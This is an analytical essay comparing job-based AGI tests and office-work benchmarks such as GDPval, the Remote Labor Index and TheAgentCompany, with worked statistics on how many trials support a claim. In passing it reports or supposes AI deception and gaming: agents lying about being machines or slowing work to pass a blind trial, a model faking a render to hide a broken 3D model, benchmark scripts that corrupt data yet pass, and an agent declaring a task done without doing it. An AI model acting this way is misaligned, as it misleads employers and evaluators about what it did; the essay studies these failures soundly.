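Most AI benchmarks use a set of questions chosen in advance. Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only "one narrow sliver of intelligence". He wants judges to be free to ask whatever they like, as in Turing's original test, but he drops the requirement that the machine pass for a person. When the Loebner Prize competition ran Turing's test, he says, entrants needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed to show intelligence.

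Keeping a job secret may not make it new to the system. A reader points out in *The Batch*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's discussion forum, that a judge can build a job only from familiar software, instructions and procedures, all of which are common in training text. The system might then pass by recombining patterns it has seen rather than by learning on the job.

This objection is strong if we want to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, since he gives less credit for skill that comes from past experience, but much weaker if we want to know whether a system can do knowledge work. A new call-centre operator also recombines what she knows about telephones, computers and annoyed customers, and her employer doesn't mind. The reader more or less accepts this, writing that such an ability would be "profoundly valuable" even if it didn't prove human-like learning.

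In practice, letting each judge choose the job also makes results hard to compare. One judge might assign three days of matching invoices to payments, and another three days of calming angry suppliers. A judge who expects AI to fail could also pick a job full of awkward exceptions, while one more favorable to AI could pick something routine. Several judges could reduce this problem by designing jobs independently and giving every job to every system, with skilled people doing the same jobs for comparison.

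Ng hopes the test will correct public expectations. He says companies justify claims that AGI is a few quarters away by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind. He has seen these claims mislead high-school students, who avoid some subjects because they think AGI will make them pointless, and chief executives, who choose projects on the assumption that AI will soon do more than it realistically can. In earlier decades, disappointed expectations led to "AI winters", when interest and funding fell. If every system failed a Turing-AGI competition, Ng would consider that "a good thing" because it would reduce the hype and the risk of an investment bubble.

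That would work only if people accepted the test as a fair account of AGI. Ng's description of what the public thinks is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it. A company whose system failed could also say that it had meant something else by AGI, though it would then at least have to explain what it did mean.

### Mann's trial period

Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the "economic Turing test" in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). An employer contracts an agent for a particular job for "a month or three months". If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it "turns out to be a machine rather than a person", it has passed for that role. Mann said he didn't invent the test. He had also discussed it on a podcast a few weeks earlier (Guo and Gil, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, 2025).

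Passing the test in one role covers only that role, so Mann would repeat it across many. He suggests a "market basket" of jobs, similar to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. His threshold is for agents to pass in about 50% of "money-weighted jobs", which presumably means that each job counts in proportion to its pay.

Weighting jobs by pay can change the result considerably. Suppose the basket contains 60 call-centre operators who earn $40,000 each and 20 lawyers who earn $150,000 each. A system that passes only as an operator can do 75% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 44% of the pay ($2.4 million of $5.4 million), so the system would miss Mann's threshold.

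The interview's page on Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, presents the test as a way of knowing "when we've achieved AGI", probably by 2027 or 2028. But in the interview, Mann called AGI "a loaded term" that he now tends to avoid at work, and said that passing for half the basket would mean "transformative AI" had arrived. By that he means AI that is changing society and the economy, whether or not it can do everything people do. He added that the exact thresholds don't matter much. So although his test consists entirely of jobs, it doesn't support the claim that AGI requires the ability to do all knowledge work.

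In Mann's description, the employer learns that the agent is a machine only after deciding to hire it, so neither dislike of machines nor enthusiasm for them can affect the decision. But this secrecy would be hard to maintain. An agent that drafts a two-page document in two minutes is obviously a machine, so it might have to work slowly on purpose, much as the Loebner entrants had to make typing errors. It would also need an excuse for never turning on its camera. And if a colleague asked whether it was a person, an honest agent would have to say no, and the trial would no longer be blind. Taken literally, the test therefore favours agents that are willing to lie about what they are.

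### Suleyman's $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed a test without an employer. His "modern Turing test" gives an AI system $100,000 to turn into $1 million, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). The system has to think of an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. Suleyman expected a system to pass within two years, by about mid-2025.

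He didn't offer this as a test for AGI either. He wanted to measure "artificial capable intelligence", programs that can set goals and carry out complex tasks with very little human help. He thought the industry paid too much attention to the distant prospect of AGI, according to Bloomberg's account, quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023).

The test's result is easy to check from a bank statement, but making money is a poor measure of ability to do office work. Most good bookkeepers couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million, and their jobs don't require it. Language Log points out that many intelligent and capable people would refuse to take the test or would do badly at it. People in other fields could equally propose tests based on their own specialities, such as managing a lawsuit or planning a home renovation.

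A system could also pass by luck, as a commenter on the post notes. Someone who gambled the $100,000 at fair odds, and stopped only on reaching $1 million or losing everything, would succeed one time in ten. If a developer ran twenty systems that were no better than this, it would have an 88% chance of at least one success to announce (1 − 0.9²⁰). A single success is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many attempts the developer made.

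Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, defends the test on different grounds. He argues that anything that could *reliably* turn $100,000 into $1 million would soon acquire great wealth and power, so the test would identify systems likely to have a large effect on the world. He seems to be right, but a system could be extremely useful in an office long before it could make such returns reliably.

### Which parts of an office job they reach

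The three tests differ a good deal in how much ordinary office life they include.

| Part of office work | Ng's test | Mann's test | Suleyman's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering context | Training supplies much of it, though the judge can leave gaps | Whatever the job needs over one to three months | The system researches a market and finds a manufacturer |
| Taking correction | Feedback throughout | From a manager and colleagues | From sales and complaints, with no manager |
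| Meetings | Over Zoom, if the judge includes any | If the job has them | None required |
| Vague instructions | If the judge writes them | Likely in most jobs | An exact target, with few instructions on how to reach it |
| Earning trust | Only a few days to do so | The hiring decision depends on it | Suppliers and customers must be willing to deal with the system |

Ng's call-centre example covers less of knowledge work than his test could. Operators get a lot of correction, but they mostly follow set procedures and attend few meetings. A judge could design a harder test in which the subject spends a week as a trainee analyst. On Tuesday the manager asks for "the usual figures" by Thursday. Last month's report is in a shared folder, but one region has since changed how it counts sales, and only a colleague who is on a Zoom call that afternoon knows about it. On Wednesday the manager changes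 her mind about the format. A subject who never asks the colleague would produce a neat report with a wrong total, and the judge would know what caused the error.

Mann's test should include most of this without anyone planning it, because a real job over three months will contain vague requests and missing facts. The disadvantage is that nobody knows where all of them are, so if the agent never finds out about the region's new method, its manager may not either.

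### Trusted and trustworthy

People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. An employer who hires an agent shows trust in it, but there are several ways an employer can come to hire an agent that isn't trustworthy.

A persuasive agent that writes confident, well-organised updates and apologises gracefully for its mistakes could seem better than a more accurate colleague who communicates less well. A firm might also sensibly keep an agent that makes more mistakes than a person would, because the agent is cheaper. Keeping the agent's identity secret would remove this price advantage if the employer also paid it a normal wage, but Mann doesn't say what the agent should earn.

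Undiscovered errors are the hardest problem. Suppose an agent processes 400 invoices a month and gets eight (2%) wrong. If its manager checks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 66%, so she would probably conclude that the agent is very accurate. If she does this for three months, the chance that she never sees an error falls to about 29%. That is a good reason to prefer Mann's longer trial, although some mistakes, such as a wrong entry in a tax return, might go unnoticed for a year or more.

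An employer's refusal doesn't prove that the agent did the work badly, either. A manager who once lost money because of a faulty chatbot might reject an agent that made fewer mistakes than anyone else in her department.

Ng's test is less prone to this problem because the judge designs the job and can know the right answers, but it can still occur. If the judge scored calls by customer satisfaction, an operator who confidently promised refunds that the company doesn't give would score well until customers tried to claim them. Suleyman's test is probably the worst of the three in this respect, since a seller can make $1 million from a product that doesn't work if the complaints come in late enough.

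Someone running Mann's test could deal with much of this by recording both whether the employer decides to hire the agent and what independent experts find when they separately check *all* of its work, including work that nobody had complained about. Ideally, the experts would check it again a year later. The person running the test could also put a few known errors into the files the agent receives, to see whether it reports problems.

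Mann wants to predict changes in the economy, which will happen when employers rely on machines, whether or not the machines are reliable. The hiring decision is a sensible measure for that purpose. But the experts' check matters more if we define AGI as requiring reliable knowledge work.

### How many jobs would support "all"?

Suppose a system passes in twenty different jobs drawn at random from a list of all knowledge jobs. A system that could pass in only 86% of the jobs on the list would still have about a 5% chance of passing twenty in a row (0.86²⁰). So twenty passes support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the system can do at least about 86% of the jobs. On a list of 500 jobs, there could still be up to about 70 that it can't do.

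To claim that a system can do a share *p* of jobs, we need *n* passes with no failures, where *n* is large enough that *p*ⁿ is no more than 0.05. We can allow one failure so that a single bad result doesn't decide the outcome, but the test must then be longer.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of jobs | 5 | 8 |
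| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Mann's threshold is comparatively easy to test. Five passes in a row would be enough, or 15 in 20 trials, provided that each job's chance of selection was proportional to its pay. Testing a claim of 95% is far more demanding and could require 59 passes in a row. Even a system that could do 99% of jobs would have only a 55% chance of passing that test.

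Testing a system on a sample of jobs can't prove that it can do all of them, although one failure in a fair test is enough to show that it can't. Even testing every job on the list wouldn't fully prove it, because the same job title can cover different work, such as coordinating a hospital department and coordinating a film crew.

These numbers depend on several assumptions, and the proposed tests would break some of them.

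The draw has to be random, but Ng's judge chooses the job. Judges are likely to choose work they understand and can mark in a few days, which leaves out jobs whose results take months to appear. The draws should also be independent. Twenty jobs in one company might share the same tidy files and patient managers, so we would learn much less from twenty passes there than from twenty in different companies.

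The system has to stay the same throughout the test. In the same interview, Mann said that companies were releasing new models every one to three months, so a company might replace a model before its three-month trial ended. Testers would have to keep the old version running or run all the trials at once. They would also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a developer who keeps running trials until the system passes twenty in a row will eventually succeed even with a fairly mediocre system.

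Finally, the calculation treats every verdict as correct. If employers wrongly keep half of the agents that do a job badly, 59 hires in a row support a claim of only about 90%, and 20 support about 72%. Chance can also affect Ng's comparison with a person. If a skilled operator resolves 80% of 200 calls and the system resolves 74% of another 200, the margin of error on the difference is about eight points, so the judge can't tell whether the system is worse or just got harder calls. For a job that produces one report a week, a test lasting a few days would give the judge almost nothing to compare.

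### Has anyone run them?

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of Ng's test or Mann's, or a success at Suleyman's.

The nearest case to Suleyman's is a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. Plenty of shops with human managers also lose money in their first four months, so the loss alone doesn't show that a person would have done better. The leave approvals are stronger evidence of poor management, because the system made those decisions itself, while the loss may have been partly bad luck with customers.

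The closest result in these sources to Ng's call-centre test comes from Mann's interview. He said that Fin, a customer service agent from Anthropic's partner Intercom, resolved 82% of customers' problems without a human. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that Fin would pass the test, because Mann gave no figure for skilled people handling the same problems. He also said that people were left with the harder cases, and a human operator who could hand over every difficult call would have a good record too.

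Cost is unlikely to stop a large AI company from running such tests. Fifty-nine trials of three months each, with a person doing every job alongside the system, would take nearly 15 years of human work. At Miessler's average salary of $87,342, the wages would come to about $1.3 million. Judges, expert checkers and the firms' time would add to that. Mann's version would still need companies that agreed to take on workers without knowing which were machines. Ng's doesn't require that secrecy, so a company that says it has built AGI could pay independent judges to start with a few jobs and publish every result.

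## Finished work from a written brief: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Ng and Mann would test a system on a whole job, but researchers have so far graded AI systems mainly on separate pieces of paid work. Two such tests, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, came out in autumn 2025. In both, a system works alone from a written request and some files, and people compare its finished product with a professional's. The best model did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time on GDPval, while the best agent did so 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

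### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI wanted GDPval's tasks to come from economically important work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues start with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they choose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

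Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on work from their own careers. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The system gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

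OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them to compare models. Other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour. The comparison was only partly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The rankings also depended partly on taste, since two experts grading the same product agreed only about 71% of the time.

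Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% wins and ties. It was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly but had a win rate of 39.0%. Brand and Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

If two equally good experts did the same tasks, each would win or tie at least half the time. Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate of 47.6% therefore means that it was close to the experts' level on these tasks, not that it could do about half of their work. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%, so graders generally preferred its work to the experts'.

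(Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, apparently the source of the 44-occupation ranking in which GPT-6 Astra slipped. An AI judge compares the models with one another and never with a person, so the ranking can't tell us whether Astra does better work than an expert.)

Work that loses to a human's may still be usable. OpenAI asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost, and they found nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's version. But they rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that was catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and up to nearly 2% was catastrophic. At a 2% rate, an employee who completes five such tasks a week would make a catastrophic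 error about once every ten weeks.

Someone has to find the bad work, and this takes up most of the time that the model saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review each product, and would have to do the task herself if it wasn't good enough. When Patwardhan and colleagues include that time, GPT-5 makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast. If a model matched the experts on 74% of tasks and everything else stayed the same, the figure would be about 1.85, and half of the remaining time would go on reviewing. (Their estimate ignores both the cost of catastrophic mistakes and the time that firms already spend reviewing people's work.)

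### When the request leaves things out

Graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, meaning about as clear as real instructions, and 8% as under-specified. But Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to work out what a task involves, so they also tested GPT-5 on shorter requests.

The shorter requests were on average 42% as long as the originals. They left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them when experts graded its work, in particular because it struggled to figure out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a chart. They also ran this experiment on an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so the win rates don't match those in the main results.

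GPT-5 evidently depended on some of the context in the full requests. The experiment doesn't show that a person would have depended on it less, because the researchers don't describe giving the shorter requests to experts. Anyone who has to guess the format may guess wrong. GPT-5 couldn't ask for the missing details, as an employee could have, because each task consists of one request and one submission.

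The missing details were also fairly easy to fill in, because the model could find them in the files or use professional judgement. Searching the files would not reveal something that only a colleague knows. Newer models may cope better with short requests, as OpenAI says Astra does.

### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected work that freelancers had already done, mostly for clients on Upwork. The team includes Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-part definition of AGI.

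The index contains 240 projects, which cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours on average. The medians are lower, at $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few very large projects raise the averages. One project was a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations of their features. Another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments, and a third was a set of furniture layouts and bathroom designs for an apartment.

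An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. If the freelancer's version has minor flaws, they forgive similar ones in the agent's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time, probably because many of the early products had glaring errors.

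At launch, the best agent was Manus, which succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper work.

The rate has since risen very quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026, and the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the ranking of 10 November.

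| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

(The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Astra came third in November with 20.8%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the rate doubles every three months, which fits these figures. That can't continue for long, since one more doubling would bring the rate to about 83% and a second would exceed 100%.

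The rise reflects both better models and better working conditions, which the researchers also changed. In the original tests, an agent typically had an hour. By July it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent also reviewed each product and sent it back for revision. Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages as Fable 5 but scored about half as much, so the newer model must account for a good part of the improvement.

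### Eight seconds instead of eight minutes

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection in roughly 400 early evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some products had several of these problems.

Many of the failures were obvious. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in another project a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. Agents also delivered childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. A freelancer would notice most of these problems by opening the file, but the agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game. They did best on sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and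 code for charts.

By July the errors could be harder to see. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Someone who looked only at the picture would not have seen that the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans. An AI judge that can't properly operate the 3D software won't catch a faked picture, so published scores from AI judges on this kind of work should be treated with some caution.

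### GPT-5 at 39% and at 1.7%

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. Because the same models were tested on both, differences between models can't explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them from their own experience | Mostly projects that freelancers had done for clients |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Videos, 3D models, drawings, sound and web games |
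| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the occupation, who see unlabelled products | Trained evaluators, who know which product is the AI's |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the expert's | A reasonable client would accept it |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, which language models do well. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories from the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do many of those projects. They also kept only projects whose output evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which further favoured visual work.

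The same model's score can change greatly with the mix of tasks in the test. A model that passes 70% of writing tasks and 2% of multimedia tasks would score about 63% on a test that is 90% writing and 10% multimedia, and about 9% if those proportions were reversed.

File types matter partly because of the software they require. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers that some agents used, so those agents had to use free substitutes. Others relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. Some of the early failures were therefore due to the agents' tools rather than their ability.

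The longer projects in the Remote Labor Index probably don't explain much of the gap. On GDPval, the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index stayed flat or even rose slightly as projects got longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but very hard for current models, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

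The different standards make the gap more puzzling, because the Remote Labor Index's test of whether a client would accept the work is usually easier to meet than GDPval's test of whether it is at least as good as an expert's. At most about 18% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was bad or catastrophic, so it would have scored roughly 82% or more if graders had asked only whether the work was usable. A second competent freelancer should satisfy a reasonable client nearly every time, while a second expert on GDPval would win or tie only somewhat more than half the time. GPT-5's 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index was therefore further below a professional's level than a direct comparison with its 39.0% on GDPval suggests.

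The evaluators knew which product was the AI's, which could have made them judge it more harshly. The researchers rechecked 50 random cases and found no wrongful rejections, but they presumably knew which product was the AI's too. Any such bias can hardly have mattered when agents delivered eight-second videos, but it could matter more now that the best agent passes two in five projects.

### What neither test includes

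Employees usually have to find out what someone wants before producing it, but in both experiments someone had already done this. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief contained all the information an agent needed, and they told agents in their standard instructions not to ask questions. GDPval could include a task like the one-page document that Thanki's colleagues disagreed about, but only after someone had settled the disagreement and written down the answer.

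GDPval leaves out communication between people and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten know-how, personal data or a firm's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need interaction with the client, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management. It also omits customer service, recruitment, open-ended roles and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An office coordinator like Miessler's Chris spends most of his week on work that neither test includes.

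Brand and Burnham add that both tests leave out the clutter and company policies of a real office. They compare the two tests with APEX-Agents, which gives systems tasks from banking, consulting and law along with many irrelevant files. The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, well below GDPval's 74%. The irrelevant files may not explain the gap, because APEX-Agents' designers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI models. Brand and Burnham expect systems that score high on all three tests to be useful in practice, mainly as assistants that do isolated tasks.

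### From a good product to a job

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) describe a way to judge how much we can learn about a job from a graded product. They record which work activity a task represents, the conditions the system works under, what the work must provide for the next person, and which parts of that the score covers.

In one of their cases, a GDPval task, the model acts as a federal grant manager and writes a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. Experts compare the tool with a human's version. In the real job, someone would also have to get the tool approved, use it on applications and keep records that an auditor could follow. Neither the task nor OpenAI's claims for GDPval mention those steps, so Hua and colleagues call their absence a "scope boundary". The score is still good evidence about the tool's quality, but it doesn't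 show that the model can manage grants.

They use "evaluation gap" for a requirement of the task, or of the benchmark's own claim, that nobody checks. The public scoring guide for the grant task has two such gaps: it leaves out the instruction that the tool must suit every type of applicant, and it leaves out an exception for conflicts of interest. An expert comparing the whole documents might notice both omissions, but someone who only follows the scoring guide would not.

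A product can pass every check and still have serious gaps. One task in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, requires the system to write a script that uploads a particular file of user records. Hua and colleagues tried one script that uploaded invented users, one that uploaded only the first record, and one that uploaded records with scrambled email addresses. All three passed all six tests. They found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a system could alter the source data and still pass.

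To conclude that a model could do the grant manager's job, we would need to know that its tool works in use, that it does the job's other tasks equally well, and that it can decide which task to do next. GDPval gives us little evidence on any of these. Its 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count in the US government's O*NET database, or about 14%. Adding more tasks would not show whether a model can decide what to do next, because someone else has already chosen the work in every task.

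### Ruling out "all" without being able to prove it

One clear failure is enough to refute a claim to do "all" knowledge work, and the freelance projects are clearly knowledge work, since people did them for pay at a computer. Astra failed 79% of them in November, two months after Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Unsuitable software may have caused some of those failures, but it would have to have caused nearly all of them for Astra to be reliable at all knowledge work.

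The same failures are much weaker evidence of whether AI meets definitions that compare it with one person because, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, the index combines the skills of many specialists. A system could therefore fail most of the index and still be AGI as Miessler or Hendrycks defines it.

A perfect score on either benchmark would not show that a system can do all knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues say that an AI with an automation rate of 100% on the Remote Labor Index might still do worse than people at work the index leaves out. GDPval has the same limitation, and it covers only the digital part of each occupation, which can be as little as 60% of its tasks.

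Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without merely overfitting to it, would probably have general skills that let it learn new jobs. This is a reasonable argument for treating work as evidence of AGI. But all remote work includes tutoring, project management and everything else that the Remote Labor Index excludes. To test those, researchers have to give the system someone to talk to, and several groups have tried using simulated colleagues.

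## Missing information, colleagues and meetings: simulated workplaces

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index omit the work of finding out what a task requires, which is a large part of most office jobs. In *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (2025), Steve Newman complained that people were forecasting AI that could do everything humans do, although nobody in the field had described what humans do.

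Newman began such a description with help from staff at AI companies, an economist and several others. A support specialist at a software company, for example, has to learn the common problems, find her way around the firm's documents, and keep up as new bugs appear and old ones go away. When she gets stuck, she must decide whether to escalate the problem, whom to ask, and exactly what to ask for, so she doesn't waste the other person's time. Someone planning a child's summer must consult relatives and other carers, and judge when to assume something and when to check.

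Newman had no test results to support these predictions about where AI would struggle. His group wasn't sure how serious most of the gaps were, since a better prompt or extra software might close them. But they broadly agreed that learning and memory, including "learning the ropes" of a new job, would be among the last barriers.

### Patel's saxophone students

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Karpathy, bases his case against AGI arriving soon mainly on the importance of learning on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

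He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which would be respectable for a human editor's first week, but the models didn't improve as a human editor would. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one. He doubts that anyone could learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

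Patel says models do improve within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model what was wrong, its next suggestions were good, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his taste. Software that summarises earlier material only partly solves this. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

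In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Miessler replied in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that such limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology, and that a hundred hours of tinkering wasn't enough. That may be true, but few managers spend a hundred hours setting up a new employee. A better objection, in the LessWrong post *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, is that people would build their work around what models can do even if the models never learned on the job. That is a plausible economic forecast, but redesigning a job so that nobody has to learn it doesn't show that the system could do the original job.

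Products such as Claude Tag now keep notes between sessions, so less is lost than when Patel wrote. His point about the missing reason also applies to notes.

### A software firm with artificial colleagues

Researchers had already started to build simulated workplaces in which a system has to find missing information. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 175 tasks in an imaginary software start-up. The tasks cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. The firm has internal websites for code, shared files, planning and chat. Agents can use the chat to message colleagues, each played by a language model with a name, role and list of responsibilities.

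Some of the colleagues have facts that the agent needs. In one finance task, the agent has to contact the right finance director and clarify some ambiguous points with him. Xu et al. tried to make each request clear enough that a person wouldn't need to ask the requester to clarify it, though they might have to question others in the firm.

Each task has several checkpoints worth points. An agent earns half of the task's score in proportion to the points it gets, and the other half only if it passes every checkpoint. An agent with three points out of four therefore scores 37.5%.

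Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers tested for a later version of the paper, did best. It finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. We can work out from these figures that it earned on average only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't finish, so most of its failures can't have been near misses.

Agents did particularly badly on tasks that involved the chat or the online office software. They did better on programming than on administration or finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers concentrate on programming, and because firms keep their administrative records private, which leaves little data to train agents on.

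Several failures would be odd in a person. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it gave a different user that person's name. Others got stuck because they couldn't close a welcome message that covered the screen. Better tools would let agents close the welcome message, but the agent that ignored Chen Xinyi already had everything it needed to contact her.

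Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to test people on the same tasks, so we don't know how many of them a new employee would finish. Real colleagues may also be slower or vaguer than the language models that simulate them.

Later scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp was first in October 2026, with 52.4%, in AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a ranking of published results. The ranking covers only nine models and doesn't indicate whether the figure includes partial credit.

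Other groups have extended the idea. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses the same firm to test agents with a much larger set of tools. *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 tasks, delegated by people with 139 different job titles in 23 simulated organisations. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes EnterpriseArena as a test in which a system tries to keep a company in business for 132 simulated months, but in an abstract financial model rather than an office.

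*APEX-Agents* (2026), in which agents can search a project's files but have no colleagues to ask, has the clearest record of improvement of these tests. The best score at launch in January was 24.0%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

### Nine files or 775

An agent can fail at such tasks because it never finds the relevant facts or because it uses them badly. Hua and Lian (2026) separated these causes in *WorkWorlds*. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records, which they disguised. Two experts turned eight events from the company's history into tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change.

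Three agents did each task under two conditions. In one, they got only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other, they could search everything the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. Graders checked the work against 72 criteria.

| | Files an expert picked | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
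| Work met the criterion | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Work met the criterion when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The agents used evidence about equally well whether they had all the files or an expert's selection, but they found it less often when they had to search. Nearly two-thirds of their failures (175 of 272) involved evidence they hadn't read when they had all the files, compared with about a third when they had the expert's selection.

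This is a small study of one company, and the true difference in criteria met could be from about 1 to 16 percentage points. On one task, agents did worse with either expert's selection than with all the files, possibly because both experts had left out records that made the evidence easier to understand. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, so scores on tests with hand-picked files, such as GDPval, may depend noticeably on who picked the files.

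Claude Opus 5 did best with all the files, meeting 79.5% of the criteria, while GPT-5.6 Sol met 59.7%. None of the agents could ask a colleague where to look, which is probably what a new employee would do first.

### Knowing when to ask

*AI Assisted Work*, an essay for managers on LessWrong, uses the term "gap-filling" for how a good employee handles an incomplete request. She knows whether she has enough information and when a guess is safe or dangerous. In the essay's example, a system is asked to read five quarterly reports and write a strategy memo. The reports are unlikely to explain how much financial risk the firm's leaders will accept, so the system could write an impressive memo that recommends something they would never do.

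The essay blames managers for this and advises them to write "sufficient" prompts, which leave the system no arbitrary choices. This is good advice for using current systems, but a manager who has to foresee every gap has already gathered much of the context, so we shouldn't credit the system with that part of the job.

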